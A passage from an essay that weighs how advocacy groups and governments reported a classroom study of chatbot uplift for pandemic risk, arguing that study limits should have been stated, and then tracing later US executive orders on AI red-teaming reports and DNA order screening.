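The official has learned nothing new from the second and third documents but has gone from doubtful to nearly sure. If 1a3orn was right that the class would have had much the same result whether or not chatbots added anything to a search engine, the multiplier should be close to 1, and the official should barely change the 20% estimate however many documents they read.

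The charge is partly fair. The details that showed how little the class could establish did disappear, and "studies have shown" overstates any exploratory work. But NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center, Kuiken and the British government all told readers that the danger was uncertain or disputed, although the summit summary is harder to defend.

The usual reply is that precaution does not need proof. Soice and colleagues wrote that the harm from failure was "arguably too high to take chances", and the Johns Hopkins Center wanted safety rules before researchers had answered the main questions. This is a good argument for inexpensive measures and for finding out more, which is mostly what the two governments chose in 2023. It is weaker for blocking a model's release, as the Center proposed, because that could cost far more and depends on tests nobody had yet agreed on.

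The need for precaution is also no reason to leave out a study's limits. Anyone who thinks a small chance of a pandemic justifies action can say so and still report that the class had no control group. Reporting such limits would probably have made the groups more persuasive to sceptics, who often checked the sources.

### After the order

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the requirement that companies report their red-teaming results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer order, number 14409, which mainly concerns cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. According to the service, the new order broadly continues a federal approach that relies largely on voluntary tests and partnerships with companies.

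The condition on DNA orders lasted longer. Trump's separate Executive Order 14292 renewed the rule tying federal research money to the use of DNA suppliers that screen orders, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then called for ways to enforce the rule instead of relying on institutions' own assurances. The Center says this was one of its main recommendations for the plan, but that is its own account of its influence, and the MIT researchers, NTI and Helena had also asked for stronger screening. The case for screening also depended less on the chatbot tests than the case for the reporting rule did, because screening can stop an attacker who has never used a language model.
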